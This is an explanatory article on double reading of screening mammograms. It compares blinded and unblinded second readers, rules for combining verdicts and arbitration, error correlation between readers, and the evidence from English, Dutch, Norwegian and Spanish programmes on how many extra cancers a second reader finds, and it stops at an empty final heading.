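# Independent double reading and second opinions: what a second reviewer adds, and what is lost when the first verdict is known

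## What a second reader is and how two verdicts become one

In double reading, a first reader judges each case in a series, and a second reader then judges the same case. The terms come from radiology, where both people read X-ray films, but the arrangement is also common elsewhere. For example, a second pathologist reviews a biopsy slide, or a second bank employee has to approve a payment before it is sent (a four-eyes control). Whoever sets up such a check has to decide whether the second reader may see the first verdict and what happens when the two readers disagree.

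Breast screening is the best place to learn how double reading works, because the programmes are huge and many of the mistakes are eventually discovered.

### One mammogram in the English programme

A 58-year-old woman in England attends breast screening. According to the NHS guide to breast screening (2025), women get a first invitation between 50 and 53 and another every three years until they turn 71. A mammographer takes two X-rays of each breast, and the woman goes home without a result. Later, a first reader compares the images with her earlier mammograms and records an opinion, either to return her to routine screening or to recall her for further tests. Under the national guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (2024), the reader must report at least 5,000 cases a year. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) give an average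 reading time of 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram.

A second reader then looks at the same images. Suppose the first reader noticed a faint asymmetry and chose recall, but the second sees normal tissue. The case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small group decides. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) drew on a trial at 46 English centres, of which 13 gave disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group.

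The woman should have her result within two weeks of the appointment. About 96 women in 100 need nothing further. The other four come back for an examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, and one of them is found to have cancer. If the arbitrators decide that the asymmetry is harmless, the woman's next invitation will come in three years. If she finds a lump after 20 months and it proves to be cancer, she has an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between a negative screen and the next screening round. The screening service then re-examines the old images.

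### Chest films in the 1940s

Double reading is older than breast screening. It grew out of mass X-ray surveys for tuberculosis in the United States, where researchers were at first studying film formats, not readers. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, described a comparison of four formats on the whole population of a Veterans' Administration institution, about 1,200 people. Five experts agreed on their terms beforehand, and then each read all four sets of films separately. Two to three months after finishing, they reread the large standard films.

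Differences between the readers nearly hid the differences between the film formats. From the same 1,256 standard films, one expert picked 50 as suggestive of tuberculosis and another picked 100. One expert, reader N, was almost as inconsistent when he read the same standard films twice as when he switched formats. On his first reading of the standard films he missed 22 percent of the cases he called positive on his second, and he missed between 24 and 30 percent of his positive cases when he saw them in one of the other formats.

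In the same journal issue as Yerushalmy's paper, Francis Weber, who headed the federal Tuberculosis Control Division, passed on a suggestion that at least two people should read every survey film independently until someone solved the problem. Two years later, *Radiology* published Garland's *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949).

The English programme now requires double reading of mammograms. As of July 2026, the European Commission's recommendations still favoured it over single reading, though only conditionally and with moderate certainty. Some places also still use a second reader for chest films. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* covers 320,329 radiographs from routine health checks in Ishikawa, Japan, between 2018 and 2020, each interpreted by two physicians.

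### Blinded, unblinded and "independent"

Second reading is blinded if the second reader cannot see the first reader's verdict before deciding, and unblinded if they can. English centres choose which to use. With the blind option on, the national software shows the second reader the word "Entered" in place of the first opinion. Paper notes may still reveal that opinion, although Cooper and colleagues think that readers working at such volume would rarely stop to look.

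In unblinded reading, a later reader may repeat an earlier reader's mistake because they know the earlier verdict. Radiologists call this alliterative error. A second reader may pass a tumour because a colleague passed it, or recall a healthy woman because a colleague found something suspicious.

Papers on double reading often use the word "independent", but it doesn't reliably indicate whether the second reader was blinded to the first opinion. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues write in the abstract of their English trial, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, that two readers "independently evaluate each mammogram". Cooper and colleagues, using data from the same trial, also write that two experts assessed the images independently, but by their count the second reader was blinded for only 34.2 percent of the women. For the other 736,701 women, the second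 reader could see the first opinion. "Independent" in these papers seems to mean that each reader examined the images and entered a separate opinion. The European Commission's reviewers separated independence from blinding in their question, which covered double reading "independent or dependent, blinded or not".

Statisticians use an even stricter definition, under which two readers are independent only if a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely. Blinding cannot guarantee this, because a tumour that is faint to one reader is usually faint to the other. Error correlation is the degree to which two readers miss the same cases more often than expected by chance.

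### Four ways to combine two verdicts

The combination rules are easier to compare with an invented example of 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer. Each reader, working alone, flags seven of the ten cancers and 45 of the 990 healthy women.

The combined result depends on how far the two readers' verdicts overlap. Suppose both flag the same six cancers, each flags one more that the other misses, and both miss the remaining two. (If misses fell at random, the readers would both miss about one, since 30 percent of 30 percent of ten is 0.9.) Among the healthy women, both flag the same 25, and each flags another 20 alone. The readers therefore disagree about 42 women, two with cancer and 40 without.

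Five measures describe the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a reader or programme finds. One reader alone finds 7 of 10, or 70 percent.
- Specificity is the share of healthy cases that a reader or programme rightly passes. One reader passes 945 of 990, or 95.5 percent.
- The recall rate is the share of all screened women whom the programme calls back, here 52 of 1,000, or 5.2 percent.
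- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that prove right. Seven of the 52 recalled women have cancer, or 13.5 percent.
- The interval cancer rate is the number of interval cancers per 1,000 women screened. It takes years to collect.

The first four come out as follows under the different rules.

| Rule | Cancers found | Healthy women recalled | Recall rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
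| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reader alone | 7 | 45 | 5.2% | 70% | 95.5% | 13.5% |
| Recall if either reader objects | 8 | 65 | 7.3% | 80% | 93.4% | 11.0% |
| Recall only if both object | 6 | 25 | 3.1% | 60% | 97.5% | 19.4% |
| Arbitration that keeps both disputed cancers | 8 | 33 | 4.1% | 80% | 96.7% | 19.5% |
| Arbitration that dismisses one of them | 7 | 33 | 4.0% | 70% | 96.7% | 17.5% |

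If a programme acts whenever either reader objects, its sensitivity can only rise or stay level, and its specificity can only fall or stay level. The combined sensitivity is the sum of the two readers' sensitivities minus the share of cancers that both found, so 70 plus 70 minus 60 gives 80 percent. False alarms combine in the same way. In this example, a drop in specificity from 95.5 to 93.4 percent means that 20 more healthy women per thousand are called back for one extra cancer found.

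Requiring both readers to object has the opposite effect. Fewer healthy women are called back, but the programme finds six cancers where a single reader would have found seven. That is a poor use of a second reader's salary in screening. The rule makes more sense where the harm comes from a wrong "yes", as when two people must approve a payment and the second can only block it.

Discussion is harder to put into a formula. The two readers look again together, and one who overlooked a spot may see it when the other points to it. But a confident reader may also talk a colleague out of a correct suspicion. Much depends on what happens if they still disagree. In the Dutch data reported in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm and colleagues, 2009), a woman went for further tests if at least one radiologist still wanted them after the discussion.

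It also matters whether the readers reach their own verdicts before they talk. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes a Dutch test of lung cancer detection on 100 chest radiographs. Single readers had a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. Two readers working separately and blinded reached 46 and 87 percent. Two readers who sat together and agreed on one answer reached 37 and 92 percent, close to the single readers' results. The test was small, but the pattern fits the idea that people who read together mostly end up with a single opinion.

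Arbitration is meant to keep the extra cancer detections and remove the extra false alarms. In the table, the arbitrators review the 42 disputed cases and recall eight of the 40 healthy women. If they also recall both women with cancer, the programme does better than the single reader on every measure. If they dismiss one of the two, the programme loses all the sensitivity it gained from the second reader.

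The arbitrators can find at most eight cancers, because they never see the two that both readers passed. This is why the English *Breast screening* guidance can state that an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading" even though the programme relies on double reading to find more cancers. The second reader finds the extra cancers, and the arbitrator can only recall or miss them. Arbitration may still help indirectly, if readers flag more cases because they know that someone will review the doubtful ones.

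Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting*, report that readers in one screening unit disagreed about 815 women over two years. After consensus meetings, the unit recalled 312 of them, and 40 of those had cancer. If the unit had recalled every woman its readers disagreed about, it would have called back another 503. The unit could not tell from the meetings whether any of those 503 had cancer.

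Some English centres also arbitrate cases that both readers would recall, usually to bring down a high recall rate. The invented set has 31 such women, six of them with cancer. If the arbitrators clear ten of the 25 healthy women, the recall rate falls from 4.1 to 3.1 percent and specificity rises to 97.7 percent. But this creates a new risk that a third person will overrule two readers who both saw a real cancer.

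Cooper and colleagues point out that when an unblinded second reader goes along with a recall, the case can bypass arbitration. Suppose the second reader in the example agrees with ten of the first reader's 20 solitary false alarms. Those ten women now count as agreed recalls. If the arbitrators still recall one in five of the healthy women they see, the programme recalls 41 healthy women instead of 33, and the readers' recorded agreement rises.

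### Counting what both readers missed

The example is invented, so we know there were ten cancers. A real screening programme would know about only the eight it found. Based on those eight alone, recalling a woman when either reader objects would appear to have a sensitivity of 100 percent, and the two women with cancer whom both readers passed would be counted as healthy.

Yerushalmy had the same problem with tuberculosis. He needed to know who was really positive, and the films were his only evidence. For one of his comparisons, he counted a case as positive if at least three of the five experts read the standard film as positive, which gave him 61 cases. This reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a chest still counts as healthy if four experts overlooked its lesion. Adding more readers of the same films cannot fully fix this. Other evidence is needed, and in breast screening much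 of it comes from women who develop interval cancers.

According to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020), screening finds cancer in eight of every 1,000 women, and around three of those with a normal result develop an interval cancer. If all three count as misses, the programme finds 8 of 11 cancers, a sensitivity of about 73 percent.

But on review, about 80 percent of English interval cancers had left no sign on the previous mammogram. If only the other 20 percent count as misses, the same readings have a sensitivity of about 93 percent. Even the 20 percent is a judgement made with hindsight. Of every 100 interval cancers reviewed, 13 were visible but most screeners would have missed them, and another seven were visible and most screeners would have caught them. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* cites a harsher re-reading elsewhere, which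 found that around 35 percent of interval cancers had been overlooked.

So a sensitivity figure means little until one knows what the researchers counted and for how long. English researchers usually follow women for three years, until the next invitation. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, a Norwegian study, used two. Longer follow-up finds more interval cancers, which lowers the measured sensitivity even when the reading is identical. The European Commission's reviewers pooled studies with follow-up of one, two and three years, and rated their evidence as less certain partly for that reason. Studies also differ in how they classify cancers. When a woman is recalled and cleared but develops cancer before the next round, Cooper and colleagues count her as a true positive, while the Norwegian researchers count an interval cancer from six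 months after the screen onwards as a miss.

This count omits some cancers. A slow-growing tumour that both readers passed as normal may cause no symptoms before the next screening round, and if a reader finds it then, it is recorded as a success.

Comparisons between two ways of reading the same mammograms are more reliable. If one method finds eight cancers and the other finds seven, the first finds 14 percent more, no matter how many cancers both missed.

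## Three views on how a second reader should work

Most people who study double reading agree that a second reader catches some errors. They disagree about whether that reader should know the first verdict, and some think most cases don't need a second reader.

### Hide the first verdict

The argument for blinding is that a second verdict should help staff identify doubtful recalls. In the invented example of 1,000 women, the first reader recalls 52, of whom seven (13.5 percent) have cancer. A second reader who doesn't know the first verdicts would recall 31 of these women, of whom six (19.4 percent) have cancer, and pass the other 21, of whom only one has cancer. Staff then know that these 21 recalls are the doubtful ones. If the second reader simply repeats the first verdict, all 52 women stay in one group at 13.5 percent, and the programme has paid for a second reading that added no information.

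Copying is also hard to spot afterwards. Anyone who checks the record sees two matching opinions and will reasonably trust them more than a single opinion, although the second may have been copied from the first.

Cooper and colleagues trace the term "alliterative error" to a 1967 monograph by Smith, who suggested that radiologists tend to conform to their peers' opinions because they read the earlier results before forming their own. Smith thought this could happen even when radiologists return to an image they have already reported on themselves.

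In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, Duijm and colleagues in the Netherlands described second readers who tried not to look at the first opinion before deciding, because properly hiding it was too complex in a film-based service. They acknowledged that some second readers may have known it anyway, and that this could have affected the results. They expected digital mammography to bring blinded reading and automatic records of each reader's own score. Those records are a further reason to blind, because a programme can't tell how good a second reader is if the first reader's opinion influenced their scores. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, including Duijm, later compared the two methods on 87,487 digital mammograms in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, and favoured blinding.

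In England, Cooper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend blinding the second reader to the first reader's decision at centres that arbitrate disagreements, because when the second reader copies a decision to recall, the case never reaches the arbitrator. They say their results do not apply to programmes that recall every woman the readers disagree about.

Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) make the same case in pathology. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, they tested pathologists who specialise in skin on growths of pigment-producing cells, which range from harmless moles to melanoma. They concluded that a second pathologist should not see the first opinion "if the goal is to obtain an independent" diagnosis, as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022). Even participants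 who said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all were swayed, so a promise to keep an open mind is probably a poor substitute for hiding the report. The researchers don't reject second opinions, but they want medicine to refine "how these 2 heads come together", according to AJMC's *Second opinions likely influenced by initial dermatopathology diagnosis*.

### Show it

Most dermatopathologists would rather see the first diagnosis when they give a second opinion, according to Elmore and colleagues. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* likewise reports that many prefer to have the first report. These specialists do this work every day and have reasons for their preference, though it doesn't show how often laboratories actually hide the first report.

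One view is that a colleague's opinion is evidence. In the invented example, 1 percent of all the women have cancer, compared with 13.5 percent of those the first reader recalls. A second reader who examines a woman's images more closely because a colleague was worried is responding to a real, thirteenfold difference in risk.

Screening services don't hide other useful information. The English *Breast screening* guidance calls for earlier mammograms to be within reach and for the software to alert readers to symptoms the woman mentioned. It also requires anyone who recommends recall to enter a reason, which is shared with the other readers. A second reader who can see the first opinion can therefore learn what concerned the first reader and in which breast.

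People who favour blinding can answer that an earlier mammogram adds information the new images don't contain, whereas the first verdict comes from the same images that the second reader is about to examine. They can also point out that blinding can end once the second reader has entered a verdict, because nothing is lost by revealing the first one then. Arbitrators in Scotland see both verdicts. The fourth edition of the *European guidelines for quality assurance in breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2006) used this order for a related task. A panel reviewing an interval cancer first classified the old screening mammogram without seeing the later images that showed the tumour, then looked at both together and could change its classification. This order keeps much of the benefit of both methods, but it takes longer.

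Inexperienced readers may have the most to gain from seeing the first opinion. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied a Scottish service where the second reader is blinded by default but can choose to see the first reader's opinion, and can also see whose it is. They suggest that newly qualified readers could begin as unblinded second readers, as an extra chance to learn. In each case, a beginner would see what a more experienced colleague flagged and what they did not.

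But beginners may defer to a more experienced first reader. De Vries and colleagues found that second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and warn that reading less independently may lower cancer detection. If the second reader defers, the woman has in effect had one expert reading with a learner watching. That may be safer than letting the learner decide alone, but it isn't what most people mean by double reading.

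Disagreements also take time to resolve. In the Scottish service, the pairs who agreed less made more work for the arbitrator. That extra work was wasted if a glance at the first opinion would have settled the disagreement. But some disagreements are about women who have cancer, and nobody knows beforehand which ones are needless.

### Use a second reader only where it pays

In the invented example, the second reader finds one more cancer per 1,000 women. At 33 to 48 seconds per mammogram, finding it takes nine to 13 hours of reading, not counting arbitration and the tests on healthy women. Some researchers doubt that this is the best use of radiologists' time.

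Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, used data from 28,636 women in Spain to compare double reading for everyone with cheaper strategies. One strategy used two readers for a woman's first screening and one reader afterwards, when earlier mammograms are usually available for comparison. The European Commission's reviewers relied on this study for their view of costs. They accepted that double reading may not be cost-effective in some settings, and thought reading was probably a small part of a screening programme's total bill.

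Others would use a second reader only for difficult cases. Applied Radiology's *Mammography* describes a Spanish proposal to use one when there are no earlier images, when the first reader finds a small lesion or when the breasts are dense, which makes tumours harder to see. Experienced radiologists would read all other cases alone. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) call universal double reading an economic burden and ask whether one reader would be enough for Danish women with low breast density.

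The first reader's verdict can also decide who gets a second reading. Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* describes double-reading only the cases being considered for recall as the most realistic option, given Canada's limited resources. In the invented example, this means 52 second readings instead of 1,000. If the programme then recalls only the women both readers are worried about, it can miss cancers that the first reader found but cannot find any that the first reader missed.

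In French organised screening, a second radiologist instead checks the negative mammograms. In the example, that would take 948 extra readings and give the same result as recalling every woman whom either reader flags. The check also offers reassurance, a benefit that a count of cancers leaves out. The European Commission's reviewers cite interviews with 48 French women, of whom 27 had chosen the organised programme and trusted it because of this check.

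Both arrangements make blinding impossible, because a second reader who receives only suspicious cases, or only negative ones, knows what the first reader thought. Choosing cases by breast density, or because the woman is attending screening for the first time, avoids this.

In the United States, one reader is the norm. Not everyone is happy with that. Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and the American radiologist Christoph Lee wrote that "more sets of eyes would likely benefit patients" there, as quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*

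Another objection is that double reading may add to overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A woman with such a cancer may have surgery that does her no good, yet the programme counts her as a success. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, quoted by Radiology Business, found that the cancers only the second reader caught tended to be smaller and of lower grade, and said that some of them might be overdiagnosed. They might equally be dangerous cancers caught early. The researchers asked for longer follow-up and did not call for an end to double reading. Taylor-Phillips is also among those who recommend blinding.

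AI might change how much staff time a second reading takes. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) bases the case for AI on staff shortages and rising demand, and describes an evaluation of Google software as one of the readers in the NHS. The European Commission, as of July 2026, is more cautious. It recommends against replacing two readers with one reader supported by AI, but favours giving AI support to two readers. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

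### What official guidance says about blinding

The English guidance lets each service decide whether to blind the second reader. It describes blind reading as "considered by some to be the optimal methodology" and cites the Dutch comparison as evidence that blinding raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

The Dutch programme in the cited comparison did not arbitrate disagreements, so more disagreement led directly to more recalls. English centres do arbitrate, so the Dutch figures don't show that they would see the same increase in recalls.

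Of 43 centres in England, 14 used blinded reading, 23 used unblinded reading and six used a mixture when Cooper and colleagues collected their data between 2012 and 2014.

The European guidance has become less definite. In the radiology chapter of the 2006 guidelines, Rosselli del Turco, Hendriks and colleagues wrote that double reading "should be carried out independently". Cooper and colleagues describe the earlier European guidance as recommending blinding, although this passage does not use the word. The chapter made double reading mandatory in decentralised programmes. In centralised ones, it recommended a second reader for the first screening round and until the programme could fully assess its radiologists' performance, which is close to the selective approach.

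In 2019, the European Commission's reviewers suggested formal blinding for research, to improve the quality of the evidence, but made no recommendation about it for everyday screening. The July 2026 recommendation on double reading doesn't mention blinding. The lack of a recommendation for everyday screening is best read as a gap in the guidance, not as a finding that blinded and unblinded reading perform equally well.

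The European panel was split even on the value of a second reader. Ten of its 20 voting members judged the benefits small, nine judged them moderate and one abstained. The panel expected more benefit where many readers see few mammograms, so the value may differ between countries.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many false alarms one earlier diagnosis is worth, but much of it is about facts that researchers can check.

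The case for a universal second reader depends on how many additional cancers that reader finds and what kind they are. A programme has less to gain if its first readers are excellent, or if its two readers tend to overlook the same tumours, however skilled they are.

The case for blinding holds only if knowing an earlier verdict changes people's judgement, and mainly for the worse. If knowing the verdict mainly helped people notice what they would have missed, that would favour showing it.

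A change in the second reader's judgement may not change the woman's result. If the second reader copies a recall that an arbitrator would have upheld anyway, the woman still comes back for the same tests, and the only difference is that the arbitrator has one fewer case. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2020), in *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, sort studies by whether the readers were blinded and by how the programme combined their decisions, because the effect of double reading seems to depend on both. A finding from a programme that recalls every disputed case may not hold in one that arbitrates them.

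A second check may make people less careful, but this is the hardest fact to establish. A first reader may hurry because a colleague will look later, and the colleague may assume that the first reader has already caught anything obvious. People may also take more care over a verdict that a colleague will see. Cooper and colleagues noticed that first readers recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded. They thought the first readers might be reacting to whether a colleague would see their decision, but differences between the centres could also explain the result.

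Many studies of double reading cannot detect whether knowing about a second reader changes how carefully the first reader works. They use the first reader's verdicts in a double-reading programme to estimate how a single reader would have performed, but that reader knew that someone else would look at the same images. To measure the effect, a study would have to compare these readers with people who know that nobody will check their work.

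## How many more cancers does a second reader find?

In routine breast screening, a second reader raises the number of cancers found by about 7 to 16 percent, depending on the programme. The increase would be much larger if two equally good readers made their mistakes independently. Real pairs fall short of that mostly because a cancer that one reader misses tends to be hard for the other to find too.

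### What independent errors would predict

Call the two readers' sensitivities s₁ and s₂. The first reader misses a share 1 − s₁ of the cancers. If errors are independent, the second reader misses the usual share, 1 − s₂, of those, and the pair together finds

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂).

For two readers who each find 70 percent, this comes to 91 percent. The pair in the invented example reached only 80 percent, because their misses overlapped. A covariance term, c, accounts for the overlap. It is the share of cancers that both readers miss, minus the share that both would miss by chance, and the pair's sensitivity becomes

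1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) − c.

In the example, both readers missed 20 percent of the cancers where chance predicts 9 percent, so c is 0.11. Covariance is awkward to compare between programmes, since it also depends on how many cancers each reader misses. The error correlation, ρ, corrects for that:

ρ = c / √[s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)].

It is 0 when misses are independent and 1 when the readers miss exactly the same cancers. In the example, it is 0.11 divided by 0.21, or 0.52.

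If two readers are equally sensitive, the second finds a share s(1 − ρ) of the cancers that the first missed, where s is each reader's sensitivity and ρ is the correlation between their detections. With s at 70 percent and ρ at 0.52, the second reader finds about one in three of the missed cancers, compared with seven in ten if ρ were zero.

### A blinded test in the Netherlands

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 digital mammograms from the southern Netherlands for about two years. Their data suit the formula unusually well because the second reader could not see the first verdict and the programme recalled every woman either reader flagged. No arbitrator could therefore dismiss a cancer that a reader had found.

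The first reader flagged 616 of the 866 cancers, a sensitivity of 71 percent, and missed 250. The second reader caught 82 of those 250. A supervising radiologist found another six by rechecking mammograms that had worried the mammographers, and the remaining 162 were interval cancers.

Coolen and colleagues do not report how many of the first reader's 616 cancers the second reader also flagged, so the second reader's own sensitivity is unknown. But all the readers came from one team of 13 radiologists, so it seems reasonable to assume that first and second readers were about equally sensitive. If so, and if their errors were independent, the second reader would have found about 178 of the 250 cancers the first reader missed, and the pair's sensitivity would have been 92 percent. The second reader actually found 33 percent of the missed cancers, which brought the pair to 81 percent. Solving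 0.33 = 0.71 × (1 − ρ), where 0.71 is the assumed sensitivity of each reader and ρ is the correlation between their errors, gives a correlation of about 0.54.

The estimated correlation depends on the sensitivity assumed for the second reader. It would be 0.43 at 65 percent sensitivity and 0.62 at 75 percent.

The second reader also added false alarms. Of the 612 added recalls, 530 were of women without cancer, so 13 percent were correct, compared with 21 percent of the first reader's recalls. But only 31 percent of the added recalls led to a biopsy, compared with 40 percent of the first reader's.

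### Why blinded readers still miss the same cancers

Faint tumours alone can explain a correlation this high. Suppose that 70 of every 100 cancers are fairly clear, and any reader has a 93 percent chance of spotting each one. The other 30 are faint, and the chance of spotting each is 20 percent. Two readers who never communicate will each find about 71 of the 100. Of the 29 that the first reader misses, 24 are faint, and the second reader finds only about nine of the 29. The correlation between their errors is 0.54, the same as in the Dutch data.

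Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, built a full model on the same idea. Each reader has a fixed tendency to flag cancers, and each cancer has a random degree of difficulty. The model adds the two and converts the sum into the probability that the reader flags the cancer. In the model, readers decide independently on any given cancer, so their misses are correlated only because some cancers are harder to flag than others.

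One study fitted a model to screening records from three countries, then simulated randomly paired readers, counting a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. Adding the second reader raised sensitivity from 60 to 68 percent in Sweden, from 79 to 85 percent in England and from 70 to 81 percent in Norway. If the readers' errors had been independent, sensitivity would have reached 84, 95 and 91 percent, respectively. The implied correlations between their errors are about 0.69, 0.60 and 0.47. The English correlation may partly reflect copying, because many second readers there could see the first opinion and the model would count any copying as case difficulty.

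Both readers miss some cancers because the tumour left no trace on the mammogram, and a third reader would have missed these too. This was true of about 80 percent of English interval cancers. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images from 46 interval cancers that followed tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes X-rays from several angles. They saw no sign of cancer in 41 percent, a cancer that had clearly been missed in 17 percent and minimal signs in the rest.

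Applying those two percentages to the 162 Dutch interval cancers shows how much depends on what counts as a miss.

| Interval cancers left out as invisible | Cancers counted | Missed by first reader | Second reader should find, if errors are independent | Second reader found | Error correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 866 | 250 | 178 | 82 | 0.54 |
| 41 percent | 800 | 184 | 142 | 82 | 0.42 |
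| 80 percent | 736 | 120 | 100 | 82 | 0.18 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, since the percentages come from programmes with other equipment or a longer screening interval. But if the English figure is roughly right for the Netherlands, the two readers were close to independent on the cancers that anyone could have seen. Which cancers those are is also debatable. In a Dutch test, *AI as an independent second reader*, one radiologist and software together flagged 29 of 102 mammograms that preceded an interval cancer.

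Unlike the Dutch data, *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) shows what each of two blinded readers decided about the same women with cancer. It uses records of 401,682 women screened at 22 English centres, of whom 6,856 had a cancer diagnosed at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. Both readers flagged 3,251 of these 6,856 women, the first reader alone flagged 262, the second alone flagged 418, and both passed 2,925. These counts give an error correlation of 0.80.

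The correlation may be less alarming than it looks, because 2,504 of the cancers were found only at the next round, normally three years later, and many of them may have been invisible or absent at the first. Without these cancers, the correlation would fall to 0.46 if neither reader had flagged any of the 2,504 women. It would be higher if the readers had flagged some of them. The English readers' error correlation on interval and screen-detected cancers alone was therefore probably at least 0.46, similar to the Dutch 0.54.

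Quinn and colleagues also found that the readers agreed on 97 percent of women who had been screened before. Nearly all of these women were healthy and easy to clear, so the agreement is little evidence of whether two readers miss the same tumours. That can be measured only among the women with cancer.

### Results from other programmes

Four programmes for which the counts are available differ more than twofold in how many extra cancers they found per thousand women.

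| Programme | Mammograms | Cancers the first reader found | Extra cancers with a second reader | Increase | Extra cancers per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Southern Netherlands, film | 106,093 | 492 | 36 | 7% | 0.34 |
| Barcelona, digital | 28,636 | 137 | 11 | 8% | 0.38 |
| England, digital | 805,206 | 6,428 | 627 | 10% | 0.78 |
| Southern Netherlands, digital | 99,013 | 616 | 82 | 13% | 0.83 |

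The English row comes from a 2018 study of the trial data, *Double reading in breast cancer screening*, which shares its main title with the review by Taylor-Phillips and Stinton. First readers at 33 centres flagged 4.76 percent of women for recall. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised the rate to 6.19 percent, but arbitration reduced it to 4.08 percent. The programme found about 10 percent more cancers than its first readers had flagged, and recalled 5,432 fewer women than the first readers alone would have.

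*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes double reading as lowering the recall rate without reducing the number of cancers found. That fits England but not the Dutch programme that recalled every disputed case, where the recall rate rose from 3.0 to 3.6 percent.

The 627 probably overstate the English gain a little. A cancer that the first reader flagged but the arbitrators dismissed is missing from the programme's total, although that reader acting alone would have found it. Norwegian data suggest that this happens. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covered 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read separately. Of the 3,024 cancers that the programme found, one of the two radiologists had read 697, or 23 percent, as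 normal. Of the 27,008 women whom one radiologist had flagged but who were dismissed at consensus, 340 were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round.

Duijm and colleagues, in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, found a smaller benefit in the same Dutch region a few years before Coolen and colleagues' study. The second reader found 37 cancers that the first had missed, one cancer was lost when disagreements were discussed, and sensitivity rose from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. Readers were much stricter about referral then, and the first reader alone would have referred 1.24 percent of women, compared with 3.0 percent in the later study. The second reading was also not fully blinded.

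The second radiologist clearly missed cancers that other people could see. Two radiographers had also read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not know their verdicts. The radiographers flagged 87 cancers that the first radiologist had missed, more than twice as many as the second radiologist found. They also flagged many more healthy women, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

The number of extra cancers found also depended on who the second reader was. Duijm and colleagues reported single-reader sensitivities from 51.5 to 75.0 percent, and two of the eight readers, both specialised breast radiologists, found 25 of the 37 extra cancers. In simulations by Gommers and colleagues, pairing English readers of similar sensitivity lowered the pairs' sensitivity from 85 to 81 percent. Pairing strong readers with weak ones was not significantly better than pairing at random.

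The European Commission's reviewers pooled seven studies with 593,318 mammograms and found that adding a second reader detected 8 percent more cancers. Posso and colleagues, who are usually cited for the claim that a second reader adds little, found the same increase in Barcelona, where two readers detected 148 cancers and the first reader alone detected 137. They described the detection rates as similar (P = 0.77), but with only 11 extra cancers, their study was too small to estimate the rate precisely.

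Its test was also weak for this question, because it compared the totals as if they came from separate groups of women, when the same women had both readings. Coolen and colleagues used a test for paired results, which is based on the women whose outcome the second reader changed. Even in Barcelona, the difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.03). With the 16 interval cancers included, the first reader missed 27 cancers and the second found 11 of them, which implies an error correlation of about 0.51. So the Spanish and Dutch readers may have behaved quite similarly, despite the studies' opposite conclusions.

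Newer studies also show that a second reader finds more cancers. In a Danish study of AI, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first human reader flagged 63.7 percent of 2,041 cancers, and the combined human reading found 73.9 percent, or 16 percent more cancers. A second reader still seems to help when the images are better. In an Oslo trial with 24,301 women, *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, one of the two readers missed the cancer in 30 percent of the cases that the pair found on ordinary mammograms and in 31 percent of those that the pair found with tomosynthesis.

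A second reader seems to contribute something that a single reader cannot achieve by being less strict. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Dutch radiologists to score their suspicion of each mammogram on a continuous scale, which let them estimate what a single reader would find at a lower threshold. Flagging another 1 percent of all women would gain only 0.29 cancers per 1,000. In the same data, single readers flagged 2.26 percent of mammograms and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000, while double reading with its usual discussion and arbitration recalled 2.33 percent of women and found 6.4.

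### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

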